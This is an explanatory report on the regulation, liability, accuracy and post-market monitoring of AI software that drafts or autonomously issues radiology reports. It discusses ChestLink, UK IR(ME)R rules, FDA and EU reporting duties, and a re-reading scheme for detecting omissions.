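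One objection to relying on human review is that the law makes the radiologist responsible without ensuring that she can check the draft properly. Under Article 14, she must be able to override the draft, and in the FDA's example she should review and finalise it, but neither text sets a minimum review time. If she misses an omission, the manufacturer can point to its instructions and the hospital to her signature. The radiologist Amy Hong asked Palmer whether radiologists might dilute their expertise by accepting mediocre drafts.

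Research on mock jurors suggests that AI can increase the blame placed on radiologists. Participants were more likely to hold a radiologist culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. One of the researchers calls this an "AI penalty" in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), and says that telling jurors about the AI's error rates makes them more sympathetic to the radiologist. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a later experiment in which participants sided with the patient less often after an AI-assisted double read than after a single read.

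These experiments concern abnormalities that the AI found and the radiologist missed, so they don't show how jurors would treat an abnormality that both missed. They do give radiologists a reason to leave doubtful findings in an AI draft, because deleting one that turns out to be real could look worse in court than ordering an unnecessary scan.

On the present evidence, human review is a reasonable safeguard against errors in what a draft says but a weak one against omissions. If a hospital gives a radiologist 12 seconds to review each normal-looking draft, and she misses a nodule that the software also missed, the main effect of her signature is to determine who is blamed for the error.

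## May software issue a report that no clinician has read?

In the EU, companies may already sell software that reports some normal examinations without a clinician. Whether a hospital may use it that way depends separately on radiation-protection law and, in the US, on rules about mammography, payment and medical licensing. UK hospitals currently may not use software this way, even if it has a European certificate.

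Part of the case for autonomy is that a hospital may lose little by giving up a review that lasts only a few seconds.

### What ChestLink does

The Lithuanian company Oxipit launched ChestLink in 2022 as the first class IIb product for autonomous chest X-ray analysis, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. Sectra, a medical imaging company, bought Oxipit in April 2026.

If ChestLink calculates with high certainty that a radiograph shows nothing a doctor would need to act on, it generates a report, and no radiologist reports the image. It sends all other radiographs to a radiologist. Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI* uses the term "partial autonomy" because ChestLink never reports an abnormality alone.

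Autonomous software clears images whose suspicion score falls below a threshold. On a scale from 0 to 100, it might clear only images that score below 3, whereas a detector might mark those above 50. The low threshold gives high sensitivity but low specificity (the share of normal images that the software clears), because many normal images would score 10 or 20 and still go to a radiologist.

This makes the task easier than drafting a full report. Software that drafts full reports can describe the pneumothorax of the man with chest pain and still omit his nodule. ChestLink would give him a false normal report only if it missed both, because either one should send his image to a radiologist. Its output is also effectively a yes-or-no answer, so sensitivity and specificity describe its accuracy well.

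Before a hospital starts using ChestLink, Oxipit runs the software on the hospital's stored radiographs and reports, perhaps a couple of years' worth, to estimate how many radiographs it could clear. Oxipit says ChestLink may automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting.

According to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, the certificate covers a "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device for chest X-ray analysis and reporting". Software that drafts emergency reports would probably also be in class IIb, even if a radiologist checked every draft, so the EU's risk classes do not clearly separate supervised from unsupervised reporting. The AI Act may not prevent unsupervised reporting either. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system, and a hospital could arguably do this by checking a sample of reports and stopping the software if its performance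 deteriorates.

Oxipit has registered ChestLink as available in 32 European countries, including the UK, but the registration does not show which hospitals let it report alone. Vara's certificate for normal screening mammograms also covers 32 countries, according to Blake. The MASAI trial supports that use only indirectly, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

### Who has to evaluate an X-ray in Europe?

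A 2013 EU directive governs medical uses of radiation. Its *Chapter VII Medical Exposures* requires member states to ensure that every medical exposure takes place under a practitioner's clinical responsibility. According to the definitions on the European Commission's legal site, that responsibility includes "clinical evaluation of the outcome".

These provisions do not expressly require the practitioner to look at every image. A hospital could argue that a radiologist takes responsibility by approving the software for certain patients, checking samples and answering for the results. The counterargument is that nobody can evaluate the outcome of an individual exposure without looking at the image. Member states write the detailed rules, so a hospital needs to check national law as well as use a certified product.

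UK law is more explicit. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R) require the employer, usually a hospital, to ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of each patient's exposure. *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) define clinical evaluation as "interpretation of the information resulting from an exposure, including the outcome and implications". They also count software as equipment if it "directly assists an operator" in the evaluation. The operator is someone the employer has authorised to carry out the evaluation.

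The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* concludes that such software "cannot be used autonomously". The guidance is not binding, and only a court could settle the point. But the NHS's *Complying with the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* also allows only trained humans to take responsibility for clinical evaluation, and *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) concludes that UK law currently prohibits autonomous reporting. The manufacturer, Oxipit (2025), agrees. It adds that concerns seem to fade if a radiologist can sign off the automatic report and the hospital has robust quality checks, but a report that a radiologist signs is no longer autonomous.

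The word "implications" in the definition also matters. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if his radiograph is normal. Software that analyses only the image can correctly report it as normal without mentioning that he may need the scan.

The law requires a trained person, but not necessarily a radiologist. The Royal College of Radiologists' *IR(ME)R* (2026) describes emergency doctors and nurse practitioners who evaluate radiographs using software that highlights possible fractures. They must look at the whole examination and record their conclusions. A UK emergency department could therefore probably use a ChestLink result without a radiologist's report if a trained emergency doctor also evaluated the image. This would not help a family doctor who receives the report but never sees the image.

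IR(ME)R covers X-rays, CT and nuclear medicine because they use ionising radiation, but not ultrasound or MRI. This law would therefore not prevent software from issuing a false normal report on an MRI scan, even though that report could do as much harm as one on a CT scan.

Even if the UK changed IR(ME)R, Article 22 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation would still let people opt out of solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Nash and colleagues conclude that hospitals would have to let patients choose a human report.

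### What would stop it in the US?

Mammography has the clearest US rule. The Mammography Quality Standards Act and its regulations require a physician who meets federal requirements for licensing, training and experience to interpret each mammogram, and the report must name that physician. FDA clearance of a product like Vara's would not remove those requirements, so a US clinic could not use it without a qualified physician interpreting each mammogram unless the rules changed.

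For chest radiographs, payment and licensing matter more. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays a professional fee for a physician's interpretation of an image, so no fee is due if no physician has interpreted it. States also restrict the practice of medicine to licensed people, so a hospital would probably need a physician to take responsibility for automatic reports. Even if the FDA authorised fully autonomous software, the most independent level on the agency's proposed scale, hospitals might have little financial reason to use it that way.

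### How accurate is ChestLink?

In the best-known test, which Plesner and colleagues published in March 2023, ChestLink analysed radiographs from 1,529 patients in Denmark. AuntMinnie reported that the software could have removed up to 28% of the normal radiographs from radiologists' work, and Plesner said the team could not find a single major mistake. Nash and colleagues cite this study and a 2024 prospective study by Sridharan and colleagues as finding sensitivities above 99% and specificities from 28% to 67%.

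A Finnish study tested ChestLink on 10,000 radiographs from primary care. In a press release about a preprint, the manufacturer reported a sensitivity of 99.8%, a specificity of 36.4% and no missed critical findings (Oxipit, 2022).

A larger UK study compared the software's classifications with 82,761 clinical reports, of which 37,048 (45%) described normal radiographs, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. Normal images are much more common among healthier patients. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024), which evaluated a different product, found that 458 of 522 radiographs (88%) from general practice and outpatient clinics were normal.

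Test results also depend on what counts as normal. Nash and colleagues point out that one study might count an image as normal only if it shows no chronic changes, while another might allow minor findings that need no treatment. Clearing an image that shows a healed rib fracture would be an error under the stricter definition but not under the looser one. The looser definition would let the software clear more images, and there is no professional consensus on which to use.

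### What would happen to 10,000 radiographs?

The table combines these figures. The first two columns use the UK share of normal images, and the third uses the share from general practice and outpatients. "Cautious" means 99% sensitivity and 28% specificity.

| | Mixed patients, cautious figures | Mixed patients, Finnish figures | Primary care, Finnish figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal radiographs | 4,500 | 4,500 | 8,800 |
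| Abnormal radiographs | 5,500 | 5,500 | 1,200 |
| Normal radiographs cleared | 1,260 | 1,638 | 3,203 |
| Abnormal radiographs wrongly cleared | 55 | 11 | 2 |
| Total removed from the worklist | 1,315 (13%) | 1,649 (16%) | 3,205 (32%) |
| Share of automatic reports that are wrong | 4.2% | 0.7% | Less than 0.1% |

The Danish figure of 28% is a share of normal images, not of the whole workload. With the UK mix of patients, clearing 28% of normal images removes only about 13% of all images. The software is most useful, and its automatic reports are most reliable, where few patients are ill. Even a small increase in sensitivity, from 99% to 99.8%, reduces the number of false normal reports from 55 to 11.

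It is misleading to compare these errors with the much larger MAIRA-X figure of 300 critical errors in every 10,000 radiologists' reports. A sensitivity of 99.8% means only that the software passes on 998 of every 1,000 abnormal images to a radiologist, who still has to find the abnormality on each one.

A fairer comparison counts the misses in the whole process:

Total misses = abnormal images wrongly cleared + (abnormal images passed on × radiologists' miss rate)

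If radiologists miss 10% of abnormal images, they would miss 550 of the 5,500 without the software. With it, on the Finnish figures, the total would be 11 + (5,489 × 0.10), or about 560. The software would add about ten misses and prevent none, because it does not help radiologists read the images it passes on.

The process could still become safer if radiologists used the time saved to read the other images better. In this example, their miss rate would have to fall only from 10% to 9.8% to offset the software's errors, or to 9.1% on the cautious figures. That seems achievable, but the rate could also rise. Nash and colleagues warn that a worklist with fewer normal images would be more tiring, and that radiologists who rarely see normal images may become worse at recognising them. Trainees also need to see normal images to learn to recognise them.

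The severity of the errors matters as well as their number. Neither the Danish nor the Finnish team reported a major miss, but if the software cleared about 3,200 of the Finnish images, as in the table, the true rate of critical misses could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 automatic reports. At that rate, a hospital that reports 145,000 chest radiographs a year, with the UK mix of patients, would issue about 24,000 automatic reports and have about 24 critical misses a year. None of these studies appears to have followed patients whose only report came from the software, and a study that did so would be the most useful evidence to gather next.

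### Does the shortage of radiologists justify it?

Supporters of autonomous reporting rely heavily on the shortage of radiologists, because when an image would go unread for a month, the alternative to an automatic report is a long wait. According to Nash and colleagues, the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, the gap could reach 40% by 2028, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Chest radiographs make up about 40% of diagnostic imaging.

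The amount of time the software would save is uncertain. Removing 1,649 of 10,000 images would save about six hours if each normal image took 13 seconds to read, as in one study of normal-looking radiographs. It would save about 87 hours if each took 189 seconds, Northwestern's average for all kinds of radiographs, which includes the time to write the report. Normal images are usually the quickest to report, so the share of time saved will probably be smaller than the share of images removed.

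Existing AI has done little to reduce radiology departments' workload. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) found that 56% of departments reported no difference and 37% reported an increase. Supporters of autonomy can reasonably reply that this is to be expected while a human still has to read every image.

Some of the benefit of autonomous reporting is available without changing the law. IR(ME)R allows triage software, so radiologists could use it to leave likely normal images until last. Patients with cancer or pneumothorax would then get faster reports, and a radiologist would still read every image. Autonomous reporting would also reassure healthy patients sooner and could save radiologists time.

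### What do the professional bodies want?

The Royal College of Radiologists describes autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced" but accepts that it could have a greater role in time. It wants evidence requirements to rise with the software's autonomy and potential effect on patients, and notes that large UK trials are exploring such uses.

The American College of Radiology and RSNA took a firmer position in an older letter to the FDA, writing that autonomous algorithms "should not be implemented at this time", according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. They wanted proof that the software would be as safe as the physicians it replaced, including in how it used clinical context and detected secondary findings. ChestLink avoids part of this objection by sending any image it does not clear to a radiologist, but it does not replace the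 radiologist's judgement about context.

In January 2024 both organisations joined the European Society of Radiology and two other societies in a statement that, according to RSNA, suggests how to assess whether a tool is suitable for autonomous use. The statement is more open to autonomous use than the letter, though it does not endorse any product.

UK policy may also change. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent body set up by the MHRA, published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, and the government has yet to respond. The commission proposed that oversight of autonomous systems should "mirror" the assessment of health professionals, according to HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*.

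Any change would have to settle who is liable. Nash and colleagues note that manufacturers' instructions usually make the professional using the software responsible for decisions based on it, which makes little sense if no professional sees the image. The Royal College of Radiologists lists sole liability for the manufacturer among the proposed models for autonomous use. That seems the best starting point for a missed abnormality, but the hospital should be liable for using the software on patients outside its intended use. Lack of public support is another obstacle. In polling for the college, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but according to Nash and colleagues only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

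A complete ban is harder to defend for routine primary-care radiographs than for emergency ones. Based on the Finnish figures, fewer than one in 1,000 automatic reports in primary care would be wrong, and patients may otherwise wait several weeks for a report. Emergency patients are more often ill, and a doctor who can evaluate the image is usually already with them. The UK could allow autonomous reporting only for routine primary-care radiographs, if a prospective trial confirms the low error rate and radiologists keep reading a random sample of the cleared images.

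## Who checks the software after it is installed?

After a sale, the manufacturer must report serious incidents, but the hospital is usually better placed to see how the software performs on its own patients. US rules do not generally require either of them to measure how many of the findings the software leaves out of its drafts are still missing from the signed reports. EU rules require more monitoring but do not specify how to do it, and the usual way of monitoring imaging AI cannot measure how many omissions remain.

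### Why performance changes

Software can get worse without anyone altering it. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two causes. Covariate shift is a change in the patients. For example, an emergency department that starts taking more trauma cases will X-ray more patients lying down, and the drafting software may omit more of their pneumothoraces. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the patient's data and the right answer. For example, a new guideline might change which nodules need a follow-up CT, making some previously correct recommendations wrong.

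Equipment and disease prevalence can also affect an AI product's performance. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) describes a scenario in which a scanner's software upgrade makes an AI product agree with radiologists less often. If pneumothorax became half as common in the earlier emergency department example, the share of marks that are correct would fall from about 16% to 8%.

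A hospital can also change how people use the software. The American College of Radiology told the FDA in December 2025 that overnight use and the number of alerts affect how often radiologists override AI, because of fatigue and automation bias. If a hospital expects more reports per shift after buying drafting software, its signed reports could get worse even if the quality of the drafts stays the same.

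Updates are common. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received software-version updates. If a drafter is built on another company's foundation model, the supplier may also alter or withdraw that model. The drafter's manufacturer can keep using a fixed version only as long as the supplier offers it.

### What the manufacturer must report

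FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives the US deadlines in the table. The EU column follows the MDR.

| | US | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 30 calendar days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 30 calendar days | 15 days, or 10 if the harm was an unexpected serious deterioration |
| Malfunction that could cause serious harm if it happened again | 30 calendar days | Normally 15 days |
| Urgent risk to public health | 5 work days | 2 days |
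| Hospital's own duty | Report deaths and serious injuries within 10 work days, but not malfunctions | Depends largely on national law |

The MDR also requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device throughout its life, including clinical follow-up. They must update the safety report at least once a year for a class IIb drafter and at least every two years for a class IIa impression generator. They must also report a significant increase in certain less serious incidents. These duties are broader than US incident reporting, but they don't specify how to measure a drafter's omissions.

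When the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to medical devices in August 2028, manufacturers will also need a system for monitoring performance, which they can combine with their MDR system. Hospitals will have to monitor the software according to its instructions and tell the manufacturer about risks. Clinical incidents will still be reported under the MDR, because the AI Act's incident reports for medical devices cover only breaches of fundamental-rights law.

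Incident reporting depends on someone noticing that a device has failed. If the draft report omits the nodule in the man with chest pain and the radiologist also misses it, a doctor may find the cancer two years later without connecting it to the software.

The US reports on AI devices reflect this weakness. Babic and colleagues linked 943 of them to 823 devices cleared by the FDA, and fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. Of the two devices with the most reports, one identified microbes and the other measured blood glucose. Every report lacked the location of the event, and 73% did not show whether a health professional had filed it. About 91% were classed as malfunctions, a category that suits a broken machine better than software that works as designed but performs poorly in one group of patients.

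Recalls often happen without incident reports. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched for US incident reports and European safety notices on 903 AI devices. They found neither for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They searched by product and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some reports or notices. Even so, a hospital should not take an empty incident record as evidence that report-drafting software is safe.

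The US rule may discourage manufacturers from looking for errors. According to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, the 30-day reporting period starts when the manufacturer receives relevant information "from any source". A company that collects radiologists' corrections could therefore find more incidents it has to report than a competitor that collects none.

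### What can the manufacturer change without asking?

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer make agreed changes to a device without a new FDA submission. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The plan has to describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

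The FDA's 2024 version of the guidance gives the example of software that flags chest radiographs on which a feeding tube may be in the wrong place. The software's plan covers retraining to raise sensitivity and support for more X-ray machines, and the manufacturer can release both changes without a new submission if they pass the tests in the plan. The manufacturer then retrains the model on the same images to detect pneumothorax as well. This change needs a new submission because the plan does not mention it, even though the new function is as accurate as the old one. In another example, a manufacturer needs a new submission for a change that is in its plan because it tested the change against a different reference standard from the one it had promised to use.

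By the same logic, a plan for a drafter could allow the manufacturer to retrain it to omit fewer small pneumothoraces, provided that it did not omit other dangerous findings more often. The plan probably could not allow the manufacturer to add treatment recommendations that the authorised product did not make. Replacing the foundation model is harder to plan for, because the change could affect every sentence the drafter writes. The manufacturer would need to specify in advance a test that could catch new errors anywhere in the report.

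The AI Act contains a similar idea. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment unless the provider defined the change in advance and documented it during the first assessment. The Act does not specify how detailed the documentation must be, and the MDR has no direct equivalent. A company could therefore have a change accepted in advance under the AI Act and still have to discuss it with its notified body under the MDR.

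Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found one for 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 (16.7%), but from a smaller set of devices. In radiology, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 34 AI devices with a PCCP by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025.

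The public summaries of those 34 plans averaged 5 out of 8 for completeness. None described continuous monitoring or how far performance would have to fall to trigger retraining. So a hospital may know that the manufacturer can change the software, but not what would prompt a change.

Users may also miss the change itself. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that 74% of the plans Dabek and colleagues studied included a way to notify users. Of those, 70% used the labelling or instructions, which a radiologist is unlikely to reread before each shift, and only 33% used a message in the software.

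The FDA has set a better rule for measurement software that has a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) requires the software's labelling to include a version history, its current performance and an explanation of how users will learn of changes. The FDA could apply the same special control to software that drafts reports.

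### What the hospital should do

*Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (Paulsen, 2024), a presentation by an FDA official, quotes the view that AI performance should be monitored where the software is used. But the FDA mainly regulates manufacturers, so most of the detailed advice for US hospitals comes from the radiology profession.

American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, is the current guidance. The college approved it in May 2026. It recommends that a hospital or practice:

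- set up a governance group with at least one physician qualified to interpret the images without AI
- keep an inventory of each product's version, intended purpose, test results and training records
- agree on acceptable performance, then test the product on local data
- monitor performance and, if useful, how often radiologists override the software
- withdraw products when necessary

The document also asks manufacturers to notify customers before releasing a new version. For generative AI that the FDA does not regulate, it recommends extra oversight, which could include review by the hospital's research ethics board. The document is educational and does not set a legal standard of care.

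Local acceptance testing can take three to six months. In one approach the college described to the FDA, a hospital first runs the product on past cases with known answers, away from patient care. A small group of radiologists then uses it on current patients, and the whole department gets access only after that. For software that drafts reports, the first stage should include small pneumothoraces and nodules from the hospital's own scanners, and the second should record both the draft and the signed report.

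A stop rule defines in advance when the hospital will suspend the software. The college's announcement, published by The ICE Community (2026), recommends such rules, but the practice parameter sets no thresholds. The college's advice to the FDA lists possible responses to poor performance, including notifying the vendor, auditing more cases, returning to the previous version and suspending access. Before buying the software, a hospital should check that the vendor can restore an earlier version and that the hospital's radiologists can manage the workload without the software's drafts.

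The college's ARCH-AI programme also recognises hospitals that follow these practices. Hospitals attest to their own compliance, and the criteria are deliberately flexible, so recognition does not prove that a particular product works well. The college plans formal accreditation, which its council may approve in spring 2027, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*.

### How Assess-AI works

Assess-AI is the college's registry for monitoring imaging AI. It covers a dozen uses, including pneumothorax. American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* explains the comparison at its centre:

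1. The hospital sends the AI result, the text of the signed report and some data on the patient and scanner, without the patient's identity.
2. A language model answers a question about the report, such as whether the radiologist reports a haemorrhage.
3. The registry compares that answer with the AI result and calculates how often they agree.
4. The hospital compares its results with national figures and looks for changes by scanner, software version or patient group.

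Staff at the hospital can then open the images on which the AI and the report disagree and decide which was right.

The college calls the language model's answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it. Extracting even one finding from a report can be difficult. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, 2025) used nine language models to search the reports of 29,766 head CTs for bleeding in the brain, and the best two achieved an AUC of 0.78.

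Comparing the software's findings with radiologists' findings is still useful for a detector. If the software starts missing pneumothoraces that radiologists find, agreement falls and someone can investigate. The registry cannot capture a pneumothorax that both miss, but radiologists usually find many that the software does not.

Comparing the software's output with the radiologist's signed report is unreliable when the software drafts reports, because the signed report starts as the software's text. If a radiologist signs a draft unchanged, the two match even if the draft is wrong. *Assess-AI* (Bizzo, 2024), a set of slides for the FDA's advisers, describes a plan to count the clinically relevant findings in the draft and the final report and analyse the differences. This would record the errors that radiologists correct, but not those they leave in.

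Suppose that an update doubles a drafter's serious omissions, and that radiologists have meanwhile become less careful:

| In 10,000 reports | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious omission | 100 | 200 |
| Share that radiologists correct | 70% | 35% |
| Corrections the registry can count | 70 | 70 |
| Serious omissions in signed reports | 30 | 130 |

The registry would show no change in corrections, although more than four times as many omissions reach patients.

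### A monitoring scheme for a report drafter

To find the missing 130, the hospital needs a reading that the draft has not influenced. Another radiologist could re-read a random sample of examinations with the same clinical information and earlier images, but without seeing the draft or the signed report. A third radiologist would settle serious disagreements, using a later CT scan if there is one. The hospital could then calculate separate omission rates for drafts and signed reports. If only the rate for signed reports rises, the problem is more likely to be the review than the software.

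The sample must include drafts that nobody edited. Reviewing only the reports that radiologists changed would again leave out the errors they missed.

The hospital can also track how often radiologists edit the drafts, which takes little extra work because the software can record edits for every report. It should count added findings separately from deleted findings and changes of wording. If radiologists suddenly added pneumothorax findings to more drafts after an update, the hospital would have good reason to investigate within days. A fall in the edit rate could mean either that the drafts have improved or that radiologists are checking them less carefully.

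Follow-up outcomes can reveal findings that every reader missed. The hospital could search for patients who returned with a pneumothorax within a week, or whose later CT showed a nodule in an area reported as clear. Many patients never have a CT, and a cancer may take years to appear, so these searches would not catch a bad update quickly. They would also find some nodules that no radiologist could have seen on the original radiograph.

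Before installing any update, the hospital or the manufacturer should run it on a fixed set of archived images with known findings. If the set includes 200 pneumothoraces, an increase in omissions from 10% to 20% would raise the number of missed cases from about 20 to 40. This test takes little of the radiologists' time and can stop a bad version before it reaches patients, but it cannot detect changes in the patients or the scanners.

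### How many examinations to re-read

Suppose that the hospital wants to detect a rise in serious omissions from 1% to 2% of drafts by comparing a period before an update with a period after it. An approximate formula for the number of re-readings in each period is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.01 and p₂ is 0.02. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The result is:

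n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The hospital therefore needs about 2,300 re-readings in each period, or 4,600 in total. If it already knew from a very large study that the old rate was 1%, about 900 re-readings after the update would be enough. An alarm set at 15 or more serious omissions would go off about 4% of the time if the rate were still 1%, and about 79% of the time if it had risen to 2%.

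Re-readers also miss findings. If they found only 70% of the omitted findings, the measured rates would be 0.7% and 1.4%, and the hospital would need about 3,300 re-readings in each period. Measuring the rate in signed reports would require even more re-readings, because fewer omissions remain after review.

Doing 2,300 re-readings would take about 121 hours at Northwestern's average of 189 seconds per report without AI. The table shows how long it would take to reach that number if each hospital re-read 5% of its radiographs.

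| | Radiographs a year | Re-readings a month | Time to reach 2,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large hospital, like the one in Singapore | 145,000 | 604 | 3.8 months |
| Small hospital | 10,000 | 42 | 4.6 years |
| Twenty small hospitals together | 200,000 | 833 | 2.8 months |

Even the large hospital would produce about 46,000 drafts in 3.8 months, and if the rate of serious omissions had doubled, those drafts would contain roughly 460 extra ones. Random re-reading is the best check on the other measures, but it is too slow to be the only way to detect a problem. A sensible stop rule would also suspend the drafter if it failed the archive test, if added findings rose sharply, or if its version changed without notice.

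### Who can do this, and who should pay?

Most hospitals could not run this scheme alone. In a February 2026 letter to the US health department, the American College of Radiology said poor connections between AI products and hospital systems make monitoring "cumbersome and costly", and that hospitals have limited staff for quality assurance. According to Bizzo, only 18 centres had ARCH-AI recognition in November 2024, though 48 more were preparing for it.

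The cost objection is strong if each small hospital must do 2,300 re-readings, but weaker if hospitals share the work. Twenty hospitals using the same version could each contribute 115 re-readings per period, which would take about six hours. The registry already has much of the technical basis for this. Fees for Assess-AI run from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and sites, plus a one-time charge of $500 for organisations new to the college's registries. Pooled averages could hide a fault in one hospital's scanner, so each hospital would still need its own acceptance test and edit records.

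Another way to limit the cost is to monitor fewer products. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025), a think-tank paper, proposes extra surveillance only for AI devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could cause meaningful harm. Software that measures an organ might not need it, but software that drafts reports on emergency patients would meet both conditions.

The college wants Medicare to link payment for AI to measurable improvements in quality, efficiency or outcomes. Medicare now usually treats AI as part of the cost of an examination, so hospitals receive no extra money for checking it. The college also asks the FDA to count participation in a registry towards manufacturers' surveillance commitments, which would give manufacturers a reason to support one. The college has an interest in both proposals because it represents radiologists and runs the registry.

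The manufacturer of a drafter should pay for most of the shared re-reading, because it earns money from every hospital and decides when to release updates. The readers should be independent of the manufacturer, and hospitals should receive the results. Hospitals should pay for acceptance testing and for checking how their own staff use the drafts, since they control the scanners and the workload. The manufacturer would probably pass some of its cost on in the price, but a hospital could then see what safe use of the drafter costs before deciding whether the time saved is worth the price.
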